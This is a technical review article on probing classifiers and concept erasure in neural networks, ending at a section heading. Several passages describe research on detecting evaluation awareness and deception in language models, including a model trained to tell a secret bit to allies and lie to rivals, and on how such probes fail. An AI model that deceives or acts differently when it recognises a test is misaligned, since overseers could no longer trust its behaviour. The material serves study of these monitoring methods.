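For tense, Zhu and colleagues compared averaged word vectors with copies to which they had added random noise. A test set of 1,024 sentences was enough for 80% power when the noise variance was 0.1, but up to 16,384 were needed when it was 0.03. BERT's vectors gave higher accuracy than the averaged word vectors, but 1,024 test sentences were too few to establish this reliably, while 4,096 were enough.

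They also propose a way to choose the size of the training set. Researchers run a small pilot, take half the difference in accuracy between the probes, and use a theoretical bound to find how many training examples would keep each probe's error within that margin. The bound covers the worst case, so its estimates are very conservative. For BERT against averaged word vectors, it gave between 158,000 and 4.6 million training examples, depending on the pilot, when about 16,000 were enough in practice. Simulating statistical power from pilot data seems to be a better guide.

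### Probes that report their own uncertainty

An ordinary probe may give a probability of 50% because it was trained on too few examples, or because it was trained on plenty and they conflict. Wang, Ku and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing*, illustrate the difference with olives. About 60% of people say that an olive is a fruit, because the category is fuzzy. Someone who has seen one olive in a martini glass and heard it called a "blicket" may also be 60% sure that an olive on a tree is a blicket, but in this case the uncertainty arises because one example is not enough to learn a new word.

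Their probe fits a probability distribution over many possible classifiers instead of a single one. Each labelled example makes the classifiers that disagree with it less likely. For a new input, every classifier gives a probability *g* that the feature is present, and the probe reports three quantities:

- The judged probability is the average of *g*.
- The "episteme" is the negative entropy of the distribution of *g*. It is high when the plausible classifiers agree.
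- The "alea" is the average uncertainty that would remain about the label if *g* were known. It is high when the label itself is fuzzy.

The probe gave a judged probability of 57% that olives are fruit, with an episteme of 2.3. It gave a judged probability of 91% that the olive on a tree is a blicket, but with an episteme of only 0.49, so the higher probability deserved less trust.

Wang, Ku and colleagues also tested the method on images of coloured shapes, after randomly changing half of the positive labels to negative. An ensemble of 100 ordinary linear probes gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 after eight or more examples, although the correct probability for these images was 50%. The Gaussian process probe's confident predictions centred on 50%.

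If a probe fails with low episteme, the researcher needs more examples. High episteme with a probability near 50% is better evidence, but only that this family of probes cannot read the feature. The classifiers in the study were essentially linear, so a feature stored as an exclusive or could produce the same result.

### The wording of the inputs

More examples do not help if the inputs are the problem. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examines probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. Researchers usually build such a probe from two sets of prompts, one announcing a test and one suggesting ordinary use. They subtract the average activations for one set from those for the other, then measure how well this direction separates new prompts of the two kinds.

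Noël wrote six ways to announce a test and six ways to suggest ordinary use, and placed them around identical task text. This gave 36 pairs of wordings. The score was how far the AUC was from 0.5 at the best layer. Across four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between this score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending only on the wording. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Four models are very few for a correlation, but the trends for each wording were similar when Noël recalculated them on separate halves of the test items. Positive and negative correlations also both appeared in two other model families.

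Only 0.8% of the variation in scores came from the model. Much of the rest came from the interaction between model and wording, as different wordings ranked the models differently. Noël used a scale from 0 to 1 to measure how reliably a study could compare models, with 0.8 as a conventional minimum. With one pair of wordings, the reliability was 0.018. Unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, and unlimited wordings to 0.541. If models differ as much as published scores suggest, however, about nine wordings would be enough to reach 0.8. A low score from a single wording is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks evaluation awareness, or has less of it than another model.

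In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) shows how an unsuitable training set can make a probe fail. Each prompt stated a secret bit, 0 or 1. Jayabahu trained the language model Gemma-2-9B to tell the bit to an ally and give the opposite answer to a rival. A probe for the true bit, trained only on conversations with allies, had an AUC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUC of 1.000 on the same activations.

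With allies, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so a probe trained only on allies could have learned to track either one. With rivals they are opposites, and this probe ranked the conversations almost exactly backwards. Its AUC of 0.006 is strong evidence that information is present, since reversing the ranking gives 0.994. The probe trained on both kinds of conversation also had about twice as many examples, so its result shows that the bit was still readable, but not how much each change to the training set contributed. The model could have kept a copy of the bit from the prompt.

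In a related experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared two probes that were both perfectly accurate on held-out conversations with allies. On the same conversations with rivals instead of allies, one probe had an AUC of 0.080 and the other had an AUC of 0.986. A positive control therefore needs to resemble the inputs on which the probe failed.

Even with suitable training data, the choice of test sentences affects the score. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a probe for grammatical links between words did worse when the words were further apart or more deeply embedded in the sentence. The same model would therefore appear to encode less syntax if the test set contained long, complicated sentences.

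### The layer and the token

Some features are easy to read at one token and much harder a few tokens later. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained linear probes to predict whether a language model's answer to a question was correct. Earlier work had usually probed the last token of the answer or the prompt. Orgad and colleagues also probed the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". For each position, they chose the best layer on separate validation data. The table gives the AUC.

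| Model and questions | End of question | Last generated token | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, trivia | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, mathematics | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trivia | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, mathematics | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

A researcher who probed only the last token in Mistral would have found a real but modest signal, and might have concluded that the model represents little about its own errors. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports a larger contrast. Probes for spontaneous deception did poorly at the last token of the prompt, while probes trained on the same model's response tokens detected instructed deception almost perfectly.

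Averaging over tokens instead of choosing one can make a probe less accurate. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found that, in Gemma-3-27B, averaging over the description of a task predicted the model's preferences visibly worse than reading a single token at the end of the user's message.

The best layer also depends on the feature. According to *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), linear probes identify the current token most easily in the earliest layers and least easily around the middle. In *How Much is Left?* (2026), probes for the number of tokens a model has left to write did badly in early layers and much better from the middle onwards. In Hai and Li's diluted data, the last layer was never the best for detecting bias, and layer 1 or 2 was best in five of eight cases.

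A probe's accuracy also depends on which stage within a layer it reads. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, ran more than 144,000 linear probing evaluations on the outputs of eight stages in each layer. With the vision model DINOv2, a probe on the final layer's output recognised 59.6% of the quick drawings in one dataset, while the best combination of layer and stage reached 68.0%. For language models, probing one fixed stage 60% of the way through the network recovered 86% of the average gain from an exhaustive search of layers and stages.

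Searching many places makes a probe less likely to miss a feature, but it also raises the score that chance alone can produce, because the researcher keeps the highest one. Noël calculated what a direction built from shuffled labels would score if it could also use its best layer. For Qwen2.5-7B, this baseline was 0.20 or 0.22 above an AUC of 0.5, depending on the prompt format. The model's published score was 0.19 above 0.5, which is below the baseline for either format, though it would look like a detection if compared only with 0.5.

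## Removing a feature to find out whether the model uses it

To test whether a network uses a feature that a probe can read, researchers can erase the feature and check whether the network does worse at its main task. Erasing a feature means altering the network's representations so that a chosen class of probes can no longer predict it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known version of this test.

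### Projecting out a probe's direction

The weights *w* of a linear probe define a direction. Moving a representation *h* along that direction changes the probe's score, and moving it at right angles does not. Projection removes the part of *h* that lies along *w*:

*h*′ = *h* − (*w*·*h* / ‖*w*‖<sup>2</sup>) *w*.

Afterwards *w*·*h*′ is 0 for every sentence, so this probe gives them all the same answer.

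Suppose a representation has two coordinates. The first is 3 for past tense and −3 for present tense. The second is 1 if the sentence contains a negation and −1 if not. If the probe reads only the first coordinate, *w* is (1, 0). Removing the component along *w* moves a negated past-tense sentence from (3, 1) to (0, 1), which erases the tense and leaves the negation unchanged.

Real representations have hundreds of dimensions, and after one projection a new probe can usually find the feature in another direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore used iterative nullspace projection, or iterative projection for short:

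1. Train a linear probe to predict the feature.
2. Project out the probe's directions, one for each value of the feature.
3. Train a new probe on the result and project again, until a new probe scores within one percentage point of the majority-class baseline.
4. Pass the altered representations to the rest of the network and measure its accuracy on the main task.
5. Start again from the original representations, remove the same number of random directions, and compare.

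Researchers conclude that the network uses a feature if erasing it lowers accuracy more than removing random directions does. As a further control, they add the feature's correct value to the altered representations and fine-tune the later layers. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that feature is enough to explain the drop.

### What BERT lost

Elazar and colleagues erased six features from BERT's last layer and measured how well it predicted words. The features included the dependency label, which is a word's grammatical role, such as subject, and the named-entity label, which marks names of people, places and so on. In the first experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before erasure was about 94%.

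| Feature erased | Majority class (%) | Probing accuracy (%) | Word prediction after erasing it (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 11.4 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 13.2 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 31.8 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named-entity label | 86.1 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
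| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could easily detect where phrases start and end, but erasing this information did no damage. Across the six features, probing accuracy did not correlate significantly with the damage from erasing a feature (*p* = 0.87), although with only six features a moderate correlation would be easy to miss.

The result for phrase boundaries applies only to the last layer and to visible words. When BERT predicted hidden words, erasing information about where phrases end lowered its accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while erasing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. Phrase boundaries mattered most in the middle layers, so BERT may have finished using them by the last one.

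The averages also hide large differences between types of words. When Elazar and colleagues erased the 12 part-of-speech tags for hidden words, accuracy fell from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. There are few conjunctions, so knowing that the missing word is one of them nearly determines the answer.

### Why repeated projection removes too much

Elazar and colleagues projected 738 directions out of 768-dimensional representations to erase the dependency label. Some of these directions overlapped, but removing 738 random ones lowered accuracy almost as much. Adding the correct labels restored accuracy to only 73.8%, so the projections must have removed other information too.

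In the two-dimensional example, suppose negation was more common in the past-tense sentences used to train the probe, and the probe learned the slanted direction (2, 1). It would still classify the tense of all four kinds of sentence correctly.

| Sentence | Original | After projecting out (2, 1) | After projecting out (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past, negated | (3, 1) | (0.2, −0.4) | (0, 1) |
| Past, not negated | (3, −1) | (1, −2) | (0, −1) |
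| Present, negated | (−3, 1) | (−1, 2) | (0, 1) |
| Present, not negated | (−3, −1) | (−0.2, 0.4) | (0, −1) |

After the slanted projection, the second coordinate is negative for both past-tense sentences and positive for both present-tense ones. A network that read negation from the sign of this coordinate, and never used tense, would now get negation wrong for two of the four sentences. Tense can still be read perfectly, so the procedure continues. The next projection removes the only remaining direction and moves every sentence to (0, 0). The two projections have erased both features, although a single projection in the right direction would have erased only tense.

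Mean projection finds the direction to remove without training a classifier. It averages the representations for each value of the feature and projects out the differences between the averages. If the four kinds of sentence are equally common, the averages are (3, 0) for past and (−3, 0) for present, so it removes exactly the direction (1, 0).

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that linear probes fail once every value of a feature has the same average representation. No linear predictor can then beat a constant answer under any convex loss, such as cross-entropy. A linear predictor's average loss on the past-tense sentences is at least its loss on their average vector, and the same holds for the present tense. If the two average vectors coincide, the predictor can do no better than to give every sentence the answer it gives at the shared average. This is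 why logistic regression failed on the exclusive-or example, where both values of the feature have the average (0.5, 0.5). They also proved the converse, that if the averages differ, some linear predictor does better than a constant.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) equalises the averages while changing the representations as little as possible. It rescales the representations so that they vary equally in every direction, projects out the directions that correlate with the feature, and undoes the rescaling. LEACE removed 17 dimensions to erase 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT. Iterative projection removed 360, and a probe still scored above the majority-class baseline.

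The choice of method also changed the conclusion about where BERT uses part of speech. Iterative projection did the most damage at layer 6, and LEACE at layer 11.

Because LEACE changes the representations so little, Belrose and colleagues could apply it at every layer of a language model in turn. Erasing part of speech this way raised the loss of LLaMA-7B from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. An older method that also equalises the averages, but changes the representations more, raised the loss to 3.24, which is worse than the 2.90 from predicting each token from its overall frequency. Using only the older method would have greatly exaggerated how much the model depends on part of speech.

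### Three erasure methods compared

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the BERT experiment with all three methods. The table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting visible words, which was 94.1% before any erasure.

| Method | Feature erased | Directions removed | After erasing the feature (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
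|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative projection | Dependency label | 779 | 8.7 | 4.7 |
| Iterative projection | Part of speech, 45 tags | 765 | 14.6 | 4.9 |
| Iterative projection | Part of speech, 12 tags | 240 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| Mean projection | Dependency label | 41 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| Mean projection | Part of speech, 45 tags | 45 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| Mean projection | Part of speech, 12 tags | 12 | 86.9 | 94.1 |
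| LEACE | Dependency label | 41 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| LEACE | Part of speech, 45 tags | 45 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| LEACE | Part of speech, 12 tags | 12 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

With iterative projection, removing random directions did more damage than removing the feature in two of the three cases, so the test could not show that BERT used either feature. One of these results, for the 45 tags, contradicts the original study, which found a large effect. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference to random factors in iterative projection, which needed to remove 765 directions in their study and 585 in the original.

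Mean projection and LEACE give clear results for all three features, because removing equally few random directions has almost no effect. The effects they find are also much smaller. Erasing the dependency label lowered the model's accuracy by 87 percentage points in the original study but by only 7 with LEACE, which is no more than erasing the 45 tags does. Most of the original drop must have come from losing other information.

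The control that restores the correct labels supports this. For the dependency label, accuracy recovered to 87.1% after iterative projection, 96.8% after mean projection and 96.6% after LEACE. The last two figures are above the original accuracy of 94.1%, but they don't prove that nothing else was lost, because Elazar and colleagues found that adding correct labels and fine-tuning raised accuracy by three or four points even when they had erased nothing.

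These figures come from single runs, but the differences between methods are too large for that to matter much. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not obtain the data to retest phrase boundaries. The original phrase-boundary result is less open to doubt, however, because iterative projection removes too much, and even that did not harm the model's performance.

### A task that cannot be done without the feature

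If erasing a feature does not affect word prediction, the network may not use the feature, or the erasure may have missed the encoding the network uses. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) addressed this ambiguity in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* by choosing a task that requires the feature, unlike a control dataset, where the feature doesn't help with the task.

The feature was grammatical number, singular or plural, and the task was to make a verb agree with its subject. BERT received a sentence such as "The boy that holds the keys … to the movies" with the verb hidden, and succeeded if it gave "goes" a higher probability than "go". The nearest noun, "keys", is plural, so copying its number would give the wrong answer.

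BERT does this task well, so it must use number somewhere. If erasing an encoding of number has no effect, the researchers can conclude only that BERT does not depend on that encoding at that point. If accuracy falls, they can be more confident that the loss of number caused it, because the task depends on little else.

Lasri and colleagues used iterative projection to erase grammatical number from one layer of BERT at a time, either at the subject or at the position of the hidden verb. Layer 0 contains the word vectors before BERT has processed any context.

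| Layer | Fall in accuracy when erased at the subject (points) | Fall when erased at the hidden verb (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 27 to 32 | 0 to 4 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 to 12 | 0 | 23 to 33 |

Removing random directions lowered performance by at most 6 points at layer 0 and 1 point elsewhere. BERT therefore seems to pass the subject's number to the verb's position by about layer 8. In the last layers, a linear probe could still read the number almost perfectly at the subject's position, but erasing it there made no difference. These layers thus encode number at that position without using it.

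The experiment also erased directions that encode grammatical number but not the subject's number, which is a better control than erasing random directions. BERT encodes number in different directions for nouns and verbs, and erasing the verb directions at the subject did not hurt the model's performance.

A probe trained on nouns and verbs together predicted the grammatical number of both with perfect accuracy. But erasing the directions it found had little effect at the hidden verb, so even a perfectly accurate probe can find directions that the network does not depend on.

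### Erasing a feature damages correlated ones

The slant of the probe in the two-dimensional example has a systematic cause. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, studied probes that place their boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. They proved that if a correlated feature also separates the examples nearest the boundary, such a probe will use it even when the right feature alone is enough for perfect accuracy. This is because using both features leaves a wider gap between the boundary and the nearest examples.

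Kumar and colleagues tested the consequences on networks that had no reason to use the erased feature. One network predicted whether a hypothesis contradicts a premise, and the feature was whether the hypothesis contains a negation word such as "nobody" or "never". These words often go with contradictions in ordinary data, so the researchers trained the network on examples that all had the same value of the feature. Iterative projection still eventually reduced the network's accuracy to chance, unless the feature and the label were uncorrelated in the data used for the erasure. Someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the network relied on negation words.

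Researchers can partly address this problem by balancing correlated features in the data used for erasure, which gives mean projection the right direction in the two-dimensional example. They can also check whether restoring the correct labels repairs the damage. If erasing tense also removed information about negation, restoring the tense labels will not bring that information back.

A gentler eraser helps too, but He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that no linear eraser can avoid the problem when the feature is associated with the main task's label. In their collection of chest X-rays, 88% of images with a chest tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without a tube. A score that averages 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise, whether or not there is a tube, therefore averages 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for the rest. Linear erasure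 of the tube requires these two averages to be equal, so the score must either stop tracking the diagnosis or depend on the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. As a result, accuracy on the diagnosis can fall even if the network never used the tube.

He and colleagues propose a version of LEACE that equalises the averages only within each diagnosis. With this version, a linear classifier regained most of the accuracy it had lost under LEACE. They designed it to protect patients' privacy, but it could also reduce false alarms in amnesic probing. It would be harder to apply to word prediction, where the label has thousands of values.

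### Second copies and nonlinear traces

Correlated features make a network seem to use a feature that it ignores. A network can also seem to ignore a feature that it uses, if it holds two copies of that feature. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) describes a representation with two identical copies of a sentence's structure. The probe learns to read one copy and the network reads the other, so altering the probe's copy doesn't change the output.

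Tucker and colleagues found signs of such redundancy in BERT. They estimated how much information its vectors carry about a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. The first half of the vector carried 2.2 nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits) and the second half 2.6, but the whole vector carried only 2.7, so most of the information must be in both halves.

To solve this, they hid a random part of the vector at each training step, so that the probe had to learn every copy. They then used the probe to edit BERT's representations towards a different reading of an ambiguous sentence. For probes trained to predict depth, edits based on the new probe changed BERT's predictions much more than edits based on an ordinary probe, which had little or no effect.

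Erasure handles copies within a vector better than a single edit does. Iterative projection continues until no linear probe succeeds, and LEACE equalises the averages in every coordinate, so both remove all linearly readable copies. But copies in other words' vectors remain. Lasri and colleagues found that accuracy fell by about 10 points at most when they stopped the hidden verb from attending to the subject, but by up to 40 when they stopped every word from doing so. Much of the information must therefore travel through other words.

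Nonlinear traces are a more serious problem, because all three methods remove only what a linear probe can detect. Elazar and colleagues erased the 12 part-of-speech tags separately from each of BERT's first seven layers, and each time trained new probes on the layers that followed. For visible words, these probes scored only 6 to 13 points below normal. The later layers had evidently rebuilt the feature in a linear form from what the erasure left behind. If erasing a feature from an early layer doesn't hurt the network's performance, the network may still be using that feature.

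After the last layer, the model has little opportunity to rebuild a removed feature, because the output stage is nearly linear. At earlier layers, there may be no general solution. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can hide a feature from every nonlinear probe without destroying other information, unless researchers know in detail how the data were generated.

### How reliable is erasure?

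Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, tried to measure both kinds of failure. They altered the subject's number in BERT's representation of a hidden verb, then applied separately trained probes to the result. Completeness measures how fully the alteration changed the intended feature. Selectivity measures how little it changed another feature, the number of a distracting noun such as "keys". Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, and all three range from 0 to 1.

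| Method, at the last layer | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative projection (removes number) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE, another linear eraser (removes number) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep (swaps singular and plural) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as iterative projection, but it moves each representation to the other side of their boundaries instead of onto them. BERT chose the right verb form 98.6% of the time before this change, but after most versions of it, BERT chose the wrong form almost every time. Canby and colleagues conclude that the most serious criticisms of these methods apply to removing a feature, not to replacing its value.

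The low completeness of the erasers is harder to interpret. A removal counts as complete if the checking probe gives singular and plural 50% each, so a score of 0.33 means the probe was still about 83% confident in one of them on average. But the score doesn't depend on whether the probe was right. Canby and colleagues point out that the subject of an English sentence is always singular or plural, so representations with number removed are unlike any in the probe's training data, and its confidence may mean little. Amnesic probing has the same problem, since the network's later layers have never received such representations either.

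### Why erasure cannot explain a failed probe

Elazar and colleagues say that amnesic probing applies only when a probe can predict the feature, and Barez and colleagues list this among its assumptions. If a linear probe for tense scores at chance, iterative projection stops before removing anything. LEACE changes almost nothing, because the average representations for each tense are already equal, apart from sampling error. Accuracy on the main task therefore stays the same, whatever the reason the probe failed.

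Elazar and colleagues add that if a probe scores at chance, the network cannot use the information anyway. Belrose and colleagues' version of this claim holds only if the class of probes is expressive enough relative to the network. The probes that could not read the sequences stored in small recurrent networks were not expressive enough.

Erasure can help researchers interpret a failed probe if another probe succeeds at a different layer of the same network. Suppose a probe can read tense at layer 5 but not at the last layer. Researchers can erase tense at layer 5 and measure performance on the main task. A drop would suggest that the network used tense before discarding it. If no probe succeeds at any layer, researchers don't know what to erase and need tests that don't depend on a working probe.

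## How to test for a feature after a probe has failed

When probes fail at every layer, researchers can still learn about the feature by changing the task the network learns, teaching the network the feature, giving it inputs that call for the feature, or studying its output.

### Three networks with the same architecture

Suppose a probe for tense scores 58% on a network trained for inference, where guessing gives 50%. The researcher trains a second copy of the architecture on a task that needs tense, much as Hermann and Lampinen trained networks to name shapes or colours, and leaves a third copy with its random initial weights. The researcher then applies the same kind of probe to all three. The table gives two invented sets of scores.

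| Result | Task needs tense (%) | Inference network (%) | Untrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 58 | 60 |
| B | 58 | 58 | 60 |

In result A, the architecture can learn tense, and the probe can read tense from a network that has learned it. The most likely explanation for the 58% is therefore that inference training did not require tense. Because the 92% is a positive control, the result now supports more strongly the claim that the inference network does not represent tense in a form the probe can read.

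The control is imperfect, since the inference network might store tense in a different form from the second network. This is a particular problem if the second network is trained to name the tense, because its output layer is usually linear, so training forces tense into a linearly readable form just before the output. A harder and fairer control is a task that depends on tense without requiring the network to name it, such as deciding whether two sentences have the same tense. The researcher should then probe several layers, because the last one may encode only whether the tenses match.

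In result B, the cause could be the architecture, the training or the probe. The second network's accuracy on its own task helps distinguish between them. If the network does that task no better than chance, it probably never learned tense. The researcher can then train it for longer, on more data or from different random initial weights. If one of these changes works, the original training was at fault. If they all fail, a limit of the architecture becomes more plausible.

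But if the second network gets 95% on a task that requires tense, it must have used tense, and the probe missed it. The probe's 58% accuracy on the inference network is then almost no evidence that tense is absent there. This reasoning holds only if the task has no shortcut. If words such as "yesterday" give the answer away, the second network may have used those instead.

Probing the untrained network shows whether inference training changed how readable tense is. A score of 60% on the untrained network suggests that training made little difference, while 80% would mean that training made tense harder to read. With 1,000 test sentences, the gap between 58% and 60% could easily be chance. Scores also vary between networks that start from different random weights, so it is best to use several copies of each network.

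Most researchers can't afford to train a large language model three times, but they can fine-tune two copies of a pretrained model, one on a task that needs the feature and one on a task that doesn't, and keep the original for comparison. A high probe score on the first copy still shows that the probe works, but the model may have learned the feature during pretraining rather than from the new task.

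### Teaching the network the feature

Researchers can also fine-tune the inference network to predict tense and compare the number of labelled examples it needs with the number needed by a copy with random weights. Unlike training a probe, fine-tuning changes every layer of the network, so it can use a partial computation in an early layer or information encoded in a form that no simple classifier can read.

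Suppose the inference network reaches 90% accuracy after 300 examples and the fresh copy reaches it after 6,000. The inference network evidently contained something that made tense easier to learn, but it might only have represented which words are verbs, not their tense. To check, the researcher can train both networks to divide verbs into two arbitrary groups, as in a control task. If the inference network learns this 20 times faster too, its advantage is general. If it is only twice as fast, most of its advantage is specific to tense or to something correlated with tense.

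If both networks need 6,000 examples, inference training probably left little that helps with tense. But training can also leave weights that are slow to adapt, which could offset any benefit. The test is most conclusive about the architecture, because if either network reaches 90%, this kind of network can learn tense.

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, measured learning speed in this way. They calculated Voita and Titov's online code, but at each step they retrained the whole network instead of a probe on frozen representations. A short code means that the network learned the feature quickly, which they called high extractability. They used this measure to study why language models don't use some features that probes can find. For example, a probe on BERT can identify who did what to whom with over 90% accuracy. Yet after fine-tuning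 on natural language inference, BERT predicts that "the lawyer followed the judge" entails "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two sentences contain the same words.

In the first experiment, a small recurrent network classified strings of ten numbers. A target feature determined the label, but a shortcut, the presence of the number 2, usually appeared with it. The table gives the length of the online code for each target feature, calculated on 200,000 examples.

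| Target feature | Code length (kilobits) |
|---|---|
| The string contains a 1 | 0.29 |
| The string begins with a repeated number | 175.74 |
| Two neighbouring numbers are the same | 242.20 |
| The first and last numbers are the same | 397.64 |

The code for the shortcut was about 0.4 kilobits. Sending 200,000 labels without a model takes 200 kilobits, so the network did worse than no model for the two hardest features. Lovering and colleagues explain that networks trained on the first few blocks of examples overfitted and then predicted later blocks badly.

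When the target was as easy to learn as the shortcut, the network stopped relying on the shortcut once 0.1% of its training examples contradicted it. The network kept making mistakes when the target was whether the first and last numbers matched, even if a large share of the examples contradicted the shortcut.

Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT, GPT-2 and three other models to judge whether sentences were grammatical, using 20 pairs of a target feature and a shortcut. One target was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and one shortcut was whether the sentence was long. They looked for the smallest share of training examples that had to contradict the shortcut for a model to perform nearly perfectly. The easier the target was to learn relative to the shortcut, the smaller this share was, with rank correlations from −0.50 for GPT-2 to −0.82 for BERT. When the target was easier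 to learn than the shortcut, the models tended to rely on the target even if no training example contradicted the shortcut.

A fine-tuned model can fail to pick up a feature that it could easily have learned. BERT and T5, another pretrained transformer, learned all 20 target features with over 99% accuracy when there was no competing shortcut. A recurrent network that started from pretrained word vectors learned only 11. The architectures also differ, so isolating the effect of pretraining would require a BERT that started from random weights. Lovering and colleagues also say they have not shown that extractability causes a model to use a feature. In *You can lead a horse to water*, a talk about this research, Pavlick (2020) adds that forgetting during fine-tuning does not explain the gap between what models encode and what they use, and that a shortage of training data does not fully explain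 it.

The same approach can test whether a model has lost knowledge that someone tried to remove, or only the ability to express it. Retraining the model on some facts and testing it on others is more informative than retraining it on the facts being tested, which it may simply learn again. For example, Malik and colleagues studied a compressed language model that answered "A" to nearly every question. They could fine-tune it on chemistry questions and test it on history. If its accuracy on history rose from about 25% towards the original model's level, the historical knowledge must have survived compression, because chemistry questions cannot teach history. If its accuracy did not rise, the knowledge might be gone, or the fine-tuning might not have repaired whatever kept the model from using it.

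### Memories that disappear from brain scans

A probe may also fail because the network does not need the feature for the current input. Researchers can change the input so that the network needs the feature, then probe again. The best-studied version of this test comes from research on human short-term memory.

Lewis-Peacock, Drysdale and colleagues, in *Neural Evidence for a Distinction between Short-term Memory and the Focus*, scanned nine people's brains while they remembered words, made-up words and pairs of tilted lines. They first trained a classifier for each person on scans taken while that person remembered one item, so that it learned to recognise the item's category. Each trial of the main task then ran as follows:

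1. The person saw two items from different categories, one at the top of the screen and one at the bottom.
2. After 10 seconds, arrows pointed to the place where one of the items had been. The next question would be about that item.
3. The question came 8 seconds later.
4. A second cue then pointed to either place with equal probability, and a second question followed.

The person had to remember both items until the second cue. The classifier detected both categories until the first cue. Evidence for the uncued item then fell until it was no higher than for the third category, which had not appeared in the trial. If the second cue pointed to that item, the evidence returned. People answered correctly in 88% of these trials, compared with 93% when both cues pointed to the same item.

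The item was no longer on the screen and the arrows did not contain it, so the brain must have kept it even though the classifier could not find it. The same classifier had detected both items a few seconds earlier, so the failure was not due to a generally weak classifier. Behavioural experiments also indicate that people keep uncued items. *Multiple neural states of representation in short-term memory* (LaRocque, Lewis-Peacock and Postle, 2014) describes how people are slower to reject an uncued item when it appears as a wrong answer, an effect that lasts for at least five seconds after the cue.

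Lewis-Peacock and colleagues consider several explanations for the disappearance. The neurons might have remained active, but too weakly for the scanner to detect. The brain might have changed the pattern in which it stored the item. Or it might have stored the item in temporarily strengthened connections between neurons, without continuous activity. To look for a changed pattern, they trained a new classifier on scans from after the first cue, labelled with the category of the uncued item. It did no better than chance. They favour the explanation that the item was stored in connections, but a second failed classifier is not strong evidence against a changed pattern, especially with only nine people and 72 trials each.

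Later studies have found uncued items in two ways, which Fulvio and Postle (2026) describe in *Effects of TMS on the Decoding and Electrophysiology of Priority*. Some researchers trained and tested a classifier on uncued items. Others trained it on cued items, tested it on uncued ones and got results below the baseline, as if the brain stored uncued items in an opposite pattern. A result reliably below chance shows that information is present, as with Jayabahu's probe, which ranked conversations almost exactly backwards.

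### Can a language model look the answer up again?

The people in these experiments could not see the items again, but a transformer can still access its earlier input through attention. If a question about tense follows a sentence, the model can work out the tense from the sentence's words after the question. So if a probe fails before the question and succeeds after it, the later success does not show that the earlier vector contained tense.

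In a left-to-right model, adding a question can change the sentence's vectors only if the question comes before the sentence. If it comes after, a probe that failed at the sentence's last word will get exactly the same score. If the question comes first and the probe then succeeds, the model can compute tense at that position when a question requires it, but it may not do so otherwise.

To match the memory experiment more closely, researchers would have to prevent later positions from attending to any part of the sentence except the position where the probe failed. If the model still answered correctly, that position must have contained information about the tense. This restriction is unnecessary for recurrent networks that compress their whole input into one state vector, because any information about the input in their later output must have been in that vector.

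Lei and colleagues trained recurrent networks on several memory tasks and found that features stayed readable even when the current task did not require them. Networks therefore do not necessarily handle unneeded items the way the brain seems to.

### What a magnetic pulse can bring back

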